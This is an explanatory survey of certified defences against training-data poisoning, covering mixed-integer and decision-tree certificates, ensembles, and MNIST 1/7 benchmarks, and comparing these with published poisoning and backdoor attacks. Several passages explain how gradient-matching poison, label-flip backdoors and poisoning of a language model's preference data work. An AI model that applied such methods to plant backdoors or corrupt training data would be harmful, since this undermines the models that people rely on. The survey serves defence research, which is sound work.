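Interval arithmetic is fast because it ignores how the quantities in a training step depend on each other. Mixed-integer programming keeps these dependencies. It finds the largest or smallest value of a quantity under constraints, when some of the variables must be whole numbers. In a neural network, a variable that is either 0 or 1 can record whether a unit is switched on.

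*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024), first released as BiCert, uses it to calculate each training step exactly. For every parameter, a solver finds the lowest and highest values the step could produce, and these become the interval for the next step. In the stroke-length example, this would give the last column of the table, and the interval would settle at about 1.25 to 3.33 instead of growing.

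MIBP-Cert has no image results. Its main test is Two-Moons, an artificial set of points in the plane that form two interlocking crescents. When the attacker may move every coordinate of every training point by 0.01, MIBP-Cert's pointwise certified accuracy is 81.4%, compared with 71.5% for FullCert. At 0.0001, the two are about equal. The network has about 100 parameters. At the smaller budget, one pass through 100 training points takes 19 seconds on average, compared with about 0.01 seconds for FullCert.

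Exact steps still leave a lot of slack, because between steps the method keeps only a separate interval for each parameter. It forgets which parameter values occur together, and which examples the attacker has already poisoned. Sosnin and colleagues measured the effect on a similar crescent dataset with 128 training points, an SVM with 10 parameters, 14 batches and one flipped label:

| Method | Total width of the 10 intervals | Computing time |
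|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
| Exact, one batch at a time | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
| Exact, five batches at a time | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Exact, all 14 batches together | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Because there were only 128 labels to flip, the researchers also retrained the model for every possible attack. For each parameter, one flip reached the exact lower limit and another reached the exact upper limit. The interval method's total width was 22 times too large, and calculating individual steps exactly removed less than half of the excess.

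Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, go further and put the attack, the training and the test into one program. It includes

- a 0-or-1 variable for each training example, which is 1 if the attacker alters that example, with a total of at most r;
- the altered features and labels;
- the gradients and parameters at every training step, tied together by the same equations that training uses;
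- a 0-or-1 variable for the prediction on each test example.

The solver then maximises the number of test errors, which gives a collective bound for the whole test set.

Each attack the solver finds gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage, and a simplified version of the problem gives an upper bound. When the two bounds are equal, the worst case is known exactly.

A certification method is sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it can certify every true claim. Interval methods are sound but incomplete. The 2026 method is both, provided the solver finishes. If time runs out first, the upper bound is still a sound certificate. Either way, the result applies only to one choice of starting parameters and one order of the data.

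The problems that it can handle are tiny. Every model in the experiments is a single linear layer, and none of the data are images:

| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, two kinds of flower | 80 | 4 | 8 examples replaced |
| Halfmoons, two crescents | 100 | 9 | label flips |
| Diabetes, predicting a number | 320 | 10 | 50 labels shifted by up to 0.5 |

The Iris model trains for four passes in batches of 20, for a total of 16 steps. On Halfmoons, the solver proved the worst case within an hour only for five label flips or fewer. A linear classifier for MNIST 1/7 would have 784 weights, and the program would need 13,007 variables just to record which images the attacker alters.

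On all these datasets, the earlier interval and step-by-step methods certify an accuracy of 0%. These methods do better on larger datasets, where a few poisoned points make up a smaller share of each batch. For now, the exact method is mainly useful for measuring how loose the faster methods' bounds are.

### Decision trees

A decision tree classifies an image by applying a short series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than some threshold. The training algorithm chooses the test that best separates the classes, splits the training images by their results, and repeats this on each group. The tree gives a new image the most common label among the training images that reached the end of the same path.

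The same idea works for decision trees, which are trained without gradients. In *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019) assume that up to r of the training examples came from an attacker. The clean set is then the training set with at most r examples removed, and the proof must cover every possible removal. Their tool, Antidote, computes the best and worst score that each question could get, keeps every question that might score best, and follows only the paths that the test image could take.

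At the end of a path, the analysis only needs to count the training points of each class. In the paper's small example, nine training points reach the end, seven white and two black. If the attacker contributed up to two of them, the share of white among the remaining points lies between 5/7 and 7/7, so the prediction is white in every case.

Antidote was tested on MNIST 1/7 with all 13,007 training images but only 100 randomly chosen test images, and it analyzed each prediction separately. For decision trees of depth two, which are 97.6% accurate on the full test set, it proved that 64 poisoned points, about 0.5% of the training set, could not change 38 of the 100 predictions. These proofs took about 13 minutes each on average. For one image of a 7, the proof held for up to 192 poisoned points.

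Some of the 38 predictions may be wrong, so the certified accuracy on these images is at most 38%, which is lower than a constant classifier's. The true robustness may be considerably higher, because proof attempts that ran out of memory or took more than an hour also counted as failures. On a black-and-white version of the images, with three questions and 64 poisoned points, a more precise version of the calculation proved 52 predictions robust, while a coarser one proved only 15.

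### Networks of infinite width

Certifying a network against label flips does not always require following the training steps. Mohgaonkar and colleagues certify infinitely wide networks, which classify an image by its similarity to the training images. The neural tangent kernel, which measures this similarity, does not depend on the labels, so label flips cannot change it.

Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025) use the same kernel to compute exact pointwise and collective certificates for graph neural networks, which classify linked items rather than images. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues note that these certificates, too, are exact only for infinitely wide networks.

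Mohgaonkar and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 show that a certificate of this kind can cover large attack budgets on colour photographs without an ensemble, but only if the attacker cannot alter any pixels.

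## Certified accuracy compared with what real attacks achieve

For a given classifier and attack budget, there is some lowest accuracy to which an attacker could push it. Researchers can rarely compute that number, but a certificate bounds it from below, and any attack that someone has actually carried out bounds it from above:

certified accuracy at r ≤ worst-case accuracy at r ≤ accuracy under an actual attack of size r

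Clean accuracy is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because the attacker can do nothing. For the 50-partition CIFAR-10 ensemble that Wang and colleagues retrained, the worst-case accuracy against ten insertions or deletions is therefore between 46% and 70%. An attack on that ensemble could lower the upper bound, and a better proof could raise the lower bound.

Certified accuracy and accuracy under a real attack are comparable only if both describe the same classifier, trained in the same way, and the attack stays within the certificate's budget, though it may use less. A certificate against ten replaced images doesn't cover an attack on eleven, but it does cover faint changes to ten, so accuracy under that weaker attack is still a valid upper bound on the classifier's worst-case accuracy within the budget.

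The accuracy that remains after an indiscriminate attack is an upper bound on both the pointwise and the collective worst-case accuracy. The success rate of a targeted attack bounds only the pointwise worst-case accuracy.

Few published results allow a direct comparison between certified accuracy and accuracy under a real attack. The best-known attacks target single, undefended networks and usually poison far more images than any certificate covers.

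### Targeted attacks on undefended networks

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) attacks networks that the victim trains from scratch. The attacker can change each pixel value in 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by at most ε, on a scale from 0 to 255, and leaves the labels alone. The changes are chosen by gradient matching, so that training on the altered images moves the network's parameters in roughly the same direction as training on the target image with a false label would. The attacker knows the network's architecture but not its starting parameters or the order of the training images.

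With ε = 16, gradient matching made ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, give the target the intended label in 90% of trials, which covered ten targets with eight newly trained networks for each. In the same setting, MetaPoison succeeded in 42.5% of trials and feature collision in 1.25%. With ε = 8, on a benchmark of 100 targets, gradient matching succeeded 45% to 55% of the time on ResNet-18 but only 7% to 35% of the time on VGG11, a network with a different design. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, altering 0.05% of the images with ε = 8 fooled ResNet-18 80% of the time.

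Differentially private training reduced the attack's success on CIFAR-10, but getting it below 15% cost more than 20 points of clean accuracy.

The benchmark comes from Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, who suspected that reported success rates owed a lot to convenient test conditions. They first reproduced four attacks in roughly their original settings. Then they ran all four under common rules, with 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, ε = 8, and three kinds of network trained from scratch:

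| Attack | Success in its original setting | Success on the common benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 2.7% |

Several of the original settings were easy for the attacker. The convex polytope attack used only five poisoned images, but the victim retrained just the last layer, on 500 images in total. Small changes to a setting could also greatly reduce an attack's success. When the victim trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and randomly cropped and flipped the training images, the success rate fell to 51% for feature collision and 19% for the convex polytope attack. Mirroring the target image reduced feature collision's success rate to 7%.

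On the same benchmark, gradient matching succeeded in an average of 26% of trials across the three networks. Geiping and colleagues themselves report 30% to 41%, depending on how many networks the attacker used to prepare the poison. A low success rate for one attack is weak evidence that a network is safe, because a better attack may exist for the same budget.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied the size of the training set while keeping the poisoned share at 1%, and found no consistent trend in attack success. They conclude that a percentage alone is a poor measure of budget and cannot be used to compare attacks tested on datasets of different sizes.

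Researchers still test defences this way. *SAGE*, from 2026, follows the benchmark and uses gradient matching with 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, though with ε as high as 22.

### An invalid comparison

The 90% success rate of gradient matching and the 46% certified accuracy of the 50-partition ensemble are not directly comparable. The attack was on a single ResNet-18, while the certificate is for a vote among 50 smaller networks. The budgets also differ greatly, since modifying 500 images is a symmetric difference of 1,000 and no certificate for 50 partitions can exceed 25.

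The two numbers also don't show how well the attack would work against the ensemble, which only an experiment could settle. Each partition of 1,000 images would contain about ten of the 500 altered ones, so the poisoned share would still be 1%. The vote-counting proof assumes that all 50 networks would misclassify the target, but many might still classify it correctly, because ten faintly altered images may be too few to fool a network.

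Certificates for small pixel changes do not cover the attack either. If every pixel of 500 images changes by 16 levels, the ℓ2 distance over the whole set is about 78, far beyond the roughly 0.5 that Weber and colleagues can certify on CIFAR-10. Each image can change by an ℓ2 distance of up to 3.5, and Rose and Oprea's certificate on MNIST was already of little help at a per-image limit of 2.

For ResNet-18, the attack gives an upper bound on pointwise worst-case accuracy. If it succeeds on about 90% of targets, that accuracy is at most about 10% at 500 modifications, though the estimate is uncertain because only ten targets were tested. ResNet-18 has no certificate at that budget, so the lower bound is zero.

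Matching the budgets of an attack and a certificate is not enough if the two apply to different classifiers. Rosenfeld and colleagues' attack on an undefended network and their certificate for MNIST 1/7 both involve 520 label flips. The comparison is good evidence that the defence helps, but it does not indicate how far the defended classifier's true worst-case accuracy lies above the certified 75%.

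### Backdoors and label flips

In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) planted a backdoor without changing any training images. Their attack, FLIP, changed 1,000 CIFAR-10 labels (2%) and made the network assign the attacker's label to 99.4% of test images with the trigger, a faint wave pattern over the whole image. Clean accuracy fell by only 1.8 points. Earlier backdoor attacks had generally required the trigger to be in the training images, so many researchers thought that a developer with trusted images was safe.

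The certificate for a single infinitely wide network still covers some CIFAR-10 test images at this budget, but these images don't contain the trigger used to measure FLIP's success rate. A proper comparison would run FLIP against the certified network and compute certificates for the triggered images.

More recent backdoor attacks can work with fewer poisoned images or get past defences that stopped older ones. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) reports results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 250 poisoned images. The early attack BadNets fooled an undefended network on 99.97% of triggered images, but on no more than 26% after any of three defences. The paper's new attack still fooled the network on more than 58% of triggered images after one of these defences, FE-tuning, which retrains the network's earlier layers after the attack.

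*Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) describes an attack with a 98.91% success rate on the same network and dataset, using 1,000 poisoned images, or 2% of the training set. The attacker must also control the software that compresses the images, which is a strong assumption. Since the attackers in these papers have different powers, it is hard to say which attack is now the strongest. Either attack's budget would exceed the largest possible certificate of a 250-partition ensemble, which is 125 insertions or deletions.

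### Attacks on overall accuracy

Reducing a neural network's overall accuracy seems to be much harder than changing a few of its predictions. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), Lu, Kamath and Yu developed an attack for this purpose that generates thousands of poisoned points in one pass and does much more damage than earlier attacks. But they list as a limitation that accuracy does not fall by far more than the poisoned fraction, though drops that large appear to be possible in simpler settings.

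Their follow-up, *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), looks for poison that would make training end at a chosen set of bad parameters. It also derives a threshold meant to predict how much poison a given set of parameters requires. The experiments cover a linear model and two small neural networks on MNIST, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, all retrained from scratch on the clean and poisoned data together.

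If such attacks are close to the best possible, certified accuracy greatly overstates the danger that indiscriminate attacks pose to neural networks. But much stronger attacks may exist. Targeted attacks on networks trained from scratch mostly failed until stronger ones appeared in 2020.

### A valid comparison

For infinitely wide networks, Mohgaonkar and colleagues compute a lower and an upper bound on each ensemble's true radius, measured in label flips. The two bounds nearly coincide in their plots. For a single strongly regularised network with two classes, the bounds are equal because the method finds the smallest attack that works.

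The usual vote-counting certificate can underestimate the true radius. On CIFAR-10 with 10 partitions, it cannot certify more than 5 flips, while the median true radius is about 219. With 1,000 partitions, the certified and true medians are both 173.

Some certificates are much too cautious, but others already give the largest radius possible for their classifier, so a larger radius would require a different classifier. A large gap between attacks and certificates therefore doesn't by itself show that the certificate is too cautious.

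Steinhardt and colleagues' 4% attack and 7% bound for MNIST 1/7 also describe one classifier and one budget, though the bound is approximate.

### Bounds for linear classifiers

The November 2025 study by Gupta and colleagues attempts a similar bracket for linear classifiers with two classes. An attacker wants a test point x_t to receive the label y_t and may change only training labels. The quantity of interest is

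r = the smallest number of training labels that a linear classifier f gets wrong, among all f with f(x_t) = y_t

If the attacker changes exactly those labels, f fits the whole poisoned training set and gives the test point the desired label. In one example, changing two training labels from "0" to "4" is enough to make the model classify a handwritten 0 as a 4.

Deciding whether r is below a given number is NP-complete. A proposed answer is easy to check by counting the classifier's mistakes. To show that finding the answer is hard, Gupta and colleagues start from vertex cover, the problem of finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. They turn each point and link into a training example so that r, the fewest label changes, equals the size of the smallest cover. In a triangle, two corners touch all three sides, so r is 2. A fast method for computing r would therefore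 also solve vertex cover, for which no fast method is known.

For the lower bound, they split the training set into parts, solve each part exactly and add up the results. The sum can't exceed r, because any set of changes that works for the whole training set also works within each part. For the upper bound, they train a classifier heavily biased towards giving x_t the label y_t, and count the training labels it gets wrong.

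The bounds are usually far apart. These are averages over the test points for five of the 15 datasets:

| Dataset | Training examples | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0 and 4 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 |
| Letters, D and O | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pullovers and shirts | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,390 |
| Emo, text | 11,678 | 560 | 2,153 |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 |

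The average lower bound is below one flip on 11 of the 15 datasets. Splitting the data probably causes this, at least for Fashion-MNIST. A linear classifier with 784 weights can usually fit any labels on a few hundred images, so a small part needs no label changes and adds zero to the sum that forms the bound. The study does not include MNIST or CIFAR-10. The digits in the table come from a different dataset, with 16 numbers per image.

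Another problem with using r as a certificate is that it depends on the data and the class of linear classifiers, not on any particular trained model. If every linear classifier gets at least 100 of the clean training labels wrong, then r is at least 100 for every test point, even one so close to the trained model's boundary that a single flip might change the prediction. A real training algorithm tolerates some errors, so an attacker may need fewer than r flips.

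The upper bound doesn't guarantee a successful attack either. Once the attacker has changed the labels, some linear classifier fits all of them and makes the intended mistake, but training may produce a different one. When Gupta and colleagues retrained on the changed labels, the test point got the attacker's intended label 98% of the time on Fashion-MNIST but only 17% on the handwritten digits.

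### Attacks on certified ensembles

Published tests of attacks on certified image ensembles are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of data.

Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, extend partition voting to graphs, where a classifier labels linked items such as papers that cite each other. They prepared an attack on the links using a single network, then applied it to a certified ensemble with 800 partitions, whose accuracy hardly changed.

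In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), the attacker manipulated 10% of the examples that teach a language model which answers people prefer. In the most pronounced case, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.73% of the time against an ensemble of 20. The ensemble resisted most of the attack even though counting votes in the usual way would guarantee nothing, since all 20 partitions almost certainly contain manipulated examples.

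One likely reason is that the proofs assume the attacker fully controls every classifier the poison reaches. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* notes that a single inserted point may do little harm within a partition, depending on the task.

The other likely reason is that the attacks were weak. Gosch and colleagues note that theirs was designed to fool one network and did not account for the partitions or the vote. An attacker who knew the hash function could poison just enough partitions to overturn a chosen prediction, choosing those whose votes are easiest to change. Automating this is difficult because the usual methods would have to trace the effect of each change through the partitioning and the training of hundreds of classifiers. Gosch and colleagues call developing such attacks an open problem.

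## How the choice of MNIST 1/7 affects the results

Many results on poisoning come from MNIST 1/7, one of the 45 possible pairs of digits. These results are limited evidence about other image classifiers, because ones and sevens are easy to tell apart and a test with two labels works differently from one with ten.

### How the pair became a benchmark

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked linear SVMs trained to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. For the first pair, they took a picture of a 7 and labelled it "1". They repeatedly changed its pixels slightly in the direction that would most increase the retrained SVM's loss on 500 held-out images, retraining after each change, until the loss stopped rising. The lower stroke of the 7 straightened, making the digit look more like a 1.

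The SVMs had only 100 training images. In the runs the paper illustrates, a single poisoned point raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Results varied a lot between repeated runs, which Biggio and colleagues attribute to the small samples. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) tested the same three pairs with more than one poisoned point, and the attacker needed at least 4% to 6% of the training data to reach an error of 15–20%.

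Steinhardt and colleagues adopted the 1/7 pair but used all 13,007 training images, so 1% poison meant 130 images instead of one. Rosenfeld and colleagues followed their choice of datasets. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) returned to 100 training images, reduced to pure black and white. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) used the full pair again, alongside MNIST and CIFAR-10, because earlier papers had used them. Results "on MNIST 1/7" can therefore come from training sets that differ in size by a factor of 130.

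### Why it is convenient

With two classes, a linear classifier needs only one weight vector, and the mathematics is shorter. For example, Rosenfeld and colleagues' formula for label flips fits on one line for two classes but needs a separate derivation for ten. Biggio and colleagues also liked digits because a reader can see how the attack changed the image.

Training also takes less compute on MNIST 1/7. Jia and colleagues compared their bagging defence with methods that train 1,000 classifiers on the entire training set. One pass through the data for all 1,000 processes 13 million images on MNIST 1/7 and 60 million on full MNIST. They chose MNIST 1/7 for this comparison because the other methods do not scale.

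Rosenfeld and colleagues could also train their feature network on the other eight digits. A defender of the full ten-digit task has no such set of related, trusted images.

### Some pairs are much harder to poison than others

Suya, Zhang, Tian and Evans asked why the same attacks do much more damage on some datasets than on others. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, they ran four leading attacks against linear SVMs with no defence. The attacker could insert 3% poison, or 390 images on MNIST 1/7. Each poisoned point had to be a valid input, so no pixel could be darker than black, for instance. The four attacks mostly did similar damage on a given dataset, so the table gives only the most damaging result for each dataset. The last two columns are ratios, explained below.

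| Dataset | Clean error | Increase with 3% poison | Separation / spread | Separation / room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1/7 | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6/9 | 0.3% | 2.7 points | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4/9 | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam emails) | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |
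| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |

MNIST 1/7 had the smallest loss of accuracy. The same classifier lost almost three times as much on MNIST 4/9, which has about the same number of images of the same kind.

Clean error does not predict these differences well. Adult has by far the highest clean error but is hard to poison. Suya and colleagues filtered Enron by removing the 3% of emails nearest the decision boundary. This lowered the clean error to 0.2%, but the attacks still added 33 points to the error.

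Measuring the damage in percentage points makes some datasets look more robust than measuring it as a ratio would. Poisoning tripled the error on 1/7, from 1.2% to 3.6%, and multiplied it by ten on 6/9, but by only 2.5 on 4/9. Suya and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio might matter more where security is critical, but they classify datasets by the increase in percentage points.

### Separation, spread and room for the attacker

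They explain the differences with three quantities. All three depend on w, the weights of the SVM trained on clean data, which turn an image x into a score w·x:

- Separation is the distance between the average scores of the two classes.
- Spread is the standard deviation of the scores within a class, with the variances of the two classes averaged in proportion to their size.
- Room is the highest score minus the lowest score among all the points that the attacker may insert.

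Doubling every weight doubles the separation, the spread and the room without changing any prediction, so only their ratios are comparable across datasets. A dataset should be hard to poison if its separation is large compared with both the spread and the room.

In the invented stroke-length data, the 1s average 2 pixels and the 7s average 8. If the score equals the stroke length, the separation is 6 and the spread is about 0.8, so the ratio of separation to spread is 7.3. Strokes in an image 28 pixels wide can be 0 to 28 pixels long, so the ratio of separation to this range is 0.21. Both ratios happen to be close to those of the real MNIST 1/7 data.

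The three quantities come from a simplified problem that Suya and colleagues solve exactly. Each example is a single number, the two classes follow bell curves with the same spread, and the classifier chooses only where to put its boundary and which side belongs to which class. The most damaging attack puts all the poison at the two ends of the permitted range, with the wrong labels. If the ends are far enough out, the classifier with the lowest training loss has its sides swapped and gets nearly every clean example wrong. Otherwise the poison can only shift the boundary. A large separation relative to the spread makes swapping harder and leaves few clean examples near the boundary, where a shift would matter.

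For real datasets they prove an upper bound. With the hinge loss it reads

error after poisoning ≤ L_c + ε · (1 + room)

where L_c is the average hinge loss of the clean SVM on clean data and ε is the poisoned fraction. The poisoned SVM minimises the total loss on clean and poisoned points together, so its total cannot exceed what the clean SVM would have on the same points. The clean SVM's loss on any permitted point is at most 1 + room. This is Steinhardt and colleagues' bound U(θ), calculated for the clean model and with a cruder estimate of the worst point. Well-separated classes with little spread make L_c small, and a tight limit on the attacker's points makes the second term small.

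The stroke-length classifier with the score (length − 5)/2 has no hinge loss on the clean images, and its room (the range of its possible scores) is 14. With 3% poison, the bound on its error is 0.03 · (14 + 1), or 45%. A filter that keeps only strokes within 3 pixels of their class centre leaves lengths from 0 to 11, which cuts the room to 5.5 and the bound to about 20%.

The bound is too loose to serve as a certificate for real digits. A low hinge loss requires the average scores of the two classes to be about 2 apart. The separation-to-room ratio on MNIST 1/7 is 0.23, so the room is at least 2/0.23 ≈ 8.7. This makes the bound at least 29%, whereas the best attack reached 3.6%. The same calculation for Dogfish gives a bound of more than 100%.

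The ratios work better for ranking the datasets. They sort them into three groups that match the damage from poisoning: 1/7, 6/9 and Adult at the top, 4/9 and Dogfish in the middle, and the two Enron sets far below. The ranking is less reliable within the groups. Adult has the best ratios but not the smallest increase in error, and the order of 4/9 and Dogfish depends on which ratio is used. Because Adult's clean error is so high, Suya and colleagues computed the ratios only from test examples that the clean SVM classifies correctly, and this choice affects Adult's figures.

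The two ratios can also change independently. When Suya and colleagues protected Enron with the sphere and slab filters, the separation-to-room ratio rose from 0.01 to 0.11, close to the ratio for 4/9, but the error under attack fell only from 34.8% to 28.8%. The filters had reduced the attacker's room, while the separation-to-spread ratio was still 1.18, compared with 4.44 for 4/9.

### Trucks and ships

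A better feature extractor can change these ratios for the same images. Suya and colleagues passed the truck and ship images from CIFAR-10 through LeNet and several training checkpoints of ResNet-18, all trained on the same dataset. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's features and attacked it. Each poisoned feature had to stay between its lowest and highest values in the clean data.

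Deeper networks and longer training increased both ratios, and the damage from poisoning fell. The correlation between the damage and each ratio was −0.98. The conclusions were similar when the feature networks were trained without images of trucks or ships.

This experiment assumes that nobody has poisoned the feature networks, and it uses only a few networks and one pair of classes. Suya and colleagues say that their results show correlation, not causation. They do report that when they gradually changed one factor on MNIST 1/7 and held the other fixed, the damage also changed gradually. Their theory covers linear classifiers and attackers who only insert points, and they extend it to neural networks only in a preliminary way. They expect the same properties to matter for targeted attacks, where the position of the chosen image relative to the boundary would also matter.

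It is therefore still unclear whether 1/7 is hard to poison or has only been tested against weak attacks. The small increase in error is also for 3% poison. At 30%, an attacker who could shift the estimated class centres raised the error on the same two digits to 40% despite a filter.

### Why bagging scored 97% and earlier methods zero

Jia and colleagues made the best-known comparison of certificates on MNIST 1/7. At r = 50, bagging with 1,000 classifiers trained on samples of 50 images has a certified accuracy of 96.95%, while two earlier methods, one based on random noise and one on differential privacy, have 0%.

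In bagging, when 50 of the 13,007 training images are poisoned, 17.5% of the samples contain at least one of them, so the right label needs a proven lead of 35 percentage points. With 1,000 classifiers, that takes about 750 votes. The right label gets that many on around 97% of the test images, although each classifier is trained on only about 25 examples of each digit.

The noise method of Wang and colleagues flips random pixels and labels throughout the training set, trains a classifier on each noisy copy, and combines the classifiers' predictions by vote. The certificate counts individual changed pixels and labels, and it covers changes to the test image as well as the training set. In their experiment with 100 training digits and 10,000 classifiers, 36% of the test images were classified correctly and certified against changes to any two pixels or labels. A classifier that always predicts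 the same class does better, and Wang and colleagues describe the effectiveness of such methods as limited.

To compare this with bagging, Jia and colleagues had to convert entries into images. An attacker who replaces an MNIST image can change 784 pixels and a label, so a certificate for F entries becomes

r = ⌊F / 785⌋

A radius of 50 images therefore requires F to be at least 39,250.

They flipped each entry with probability 0.3 so that the method would start at about the same accuracy as bagging. At this noise level, Rosenfeld and colleagues' two-class formula certifies only four changed entries even if all 1,000 classifiers agree, and the exact calculation certifies about seven. The radius, counted in images, is therefore zero for every test image, and this can be calculated before training any networks.

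Dividing by 785 reduces a small certificate to zero, but a less strict conversion would not have helped. Even if a replaced image differed from the original in only 50 pixels, seven certified entries would not cover it. The main obstacles are the noise level and the number of votes. Certifying one replaced image with 1,000 votes would require a flip probability of about 0.48, which makes the training pixels and labels almost random. At a flip probability of 0.3, fewer than one classifier in 10¹¹⁵ could disagree with the majority.

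Jia and colleagues extended Rosenfeld and colleagues' defence from labels to whole images, which made it the same as the method of Wang and colleagues. The zero they report is for this version, not the original. The original linear classifier does no polling, and on this dataset it certifies at least 75% of the test images against 520 label flips. Bagging with samples of 50 cannot certify more than about 170 changes there, whether to labels or images, so the older method is clearly stronger on these two digits against an attacker who can only flip labels. When Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked their own defence, the damage followed the certified curve reasonably closely.

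### The privacy setting

The other zero belongs to the guarantee of Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*. Each poisoned point multiplies the factor in that guarantee by e^ε, where ε is now the privacy parameter and not the poisoned fraction. Their theorem can be applied to the expected accuracy or to the expected error:

accuracy after r changes ≥ e^(−rε) · clean accuracy
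error after r changes ≤ e^(rε) · clean error

Both lines leave out a small correction for δ, the extra probability by which the privacy guarantee may fail. Jia and colleagues set ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.00001, again to match bagging's accuracy at r = 0. For a clean accuracy of 97%, the two lines guarantee:

| Poisoned points r | Accuracy guaranteed by the first line | Accuracy guaranteed by the second line |
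|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 96% |
| 5 | 22% | 87% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% |

The second line gives a reasonably good guarantee for a few poisoned points, but by r = 50 neither line guarantees anything. Guaranteeing even 50% accuracy at r = 50 would require an ε of about 0.06, a fifth of the value used.

Ma and colleagues attacked privately trained models and found them more robust than the theory predicted. The analysis has also advanced since 2019. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives joint guarantees for private training and altered test images, and tests them on full MNIST and CIFAR-10 instead of only the digits 1 and 7.

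Bagging does give much stronger guarantees against replaced images than the earlier methods, as Jia and colleagues claimed. But the gap between 97% and 0% is a poor measure of how much stronger they are, because the earlier methods' settings ruled out any guarantee at r = 50.

### What changes when there are only two labels

A classifier that always answers "1" is 52.5% accurate on MNIST 1/7, much more accurate than any constant classifier is on all ten digits. A certified accuracy of 45% is therefore worthless on MNIST 1/7 but could be a useful guarantee on full MNIST.

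Having only two labels makes voting harder in one respect, because every wrong vote goes to the same rival. If the right label gets 70% of the votes, it leads by 40 points with two labels. With ten labels and evenly scattered mistakes, the strongest rival gets about 3% and the lead is 67 points. For the same training set of 60,000 images and samples of 30, bagging would certify 444 modifications with two labels and 805 with ten. Scattered mistakes also let Levine and Feizi's weakest ten-digit networks form a good ensemble even though each is right only half the time, which would be no better than guessing on a two-class task.

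MNIST 1/7 has only two labels, so each image can be misclassified in only one way, and a test on it cannot distinguish an attack that aims for any mistake from one that aims for a particular mistake. With all ten digits, these can be separate goals. For example, *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* includes an attack designed to make a classifier read 8s as 3s, regardless of how it classifies the other digits.

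A classifier needs very little training data to distinguish two classes. Chen and colleagues trained each network on about ten images from MNIST 1/7, and nearly all of the networks were more than 80% accurate. Such small samples rarely contain poison, so certified accuracy did not fall to zero until the attacker had poisoned more than 850 images, or 6.5% of the training set. A random sample of ten images from the full MNIST dataset would usually miss several digits.

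The smaller training set, however, makes the defender's task harder. If 50 training images are poisoned and each sample contains 50 images, 17.5% of the samples include at least one poisoned image on MNIST 1/7, compared with only about 4% on full MNIST. Poisoning the same fraction of full MNIST would take about 230 images.

The lead each result requires allows a fairer comparison of Jia and colleagues' results on the two datasets. Their 91.1% certified accuracy on full MNIST at r = 100 requires a lead of 31 points, and their 96.95% on MNIST 1/7 requires 35. Certified accuracy is higher on MNIST 1/7 even though the required lead is slightly larger and each classifier learns from 50 images instead of 100. Most of the difference is probably because the two digits are easier to tell apart.

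### What carries over to ten classes

The earlier methods scored zero for reasons unrelated to the digits 1 and 7. The privacy factor grows with the number of poisoned points regardless of the images, and 1,000 classifiers are too few to establish the near-unanimous votes that the noise method needs. Colour images make the conversion worse, since replacing a CIFAR-10 image changes up to 3,073 entries, compared with 785 for MNIST. Bagging's advantage over these versions of the two methods should therefore hold on larger tasks.

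Smaller differences between methods on MNIST 1/7 often disappear on tasks with more than two classes. Chen and colleagues compared three ways of drawing random samples. Including each image independently with a fixed probability was slightly better on MNIST 1/7, where certified accuracy reached zero at 868 poisoned images, compared with 855 and 857 for the other two methods. On full MNIST and CIFAR-10, the three performed almost identically. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that regularisation substantially raised certified accuracy on MNIST 1/7 but made little difference with ten digits. Rose and Oprea's label noise also helped only on two-class tasks.

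Conversely, testing on MNIST 1/7 can understate a defense's benefit. The second round of Run-Off Election added several points on full MNIST. With only two labels, the second round is the same as the first, so a test on 1s and 7s would show no benefit from it.

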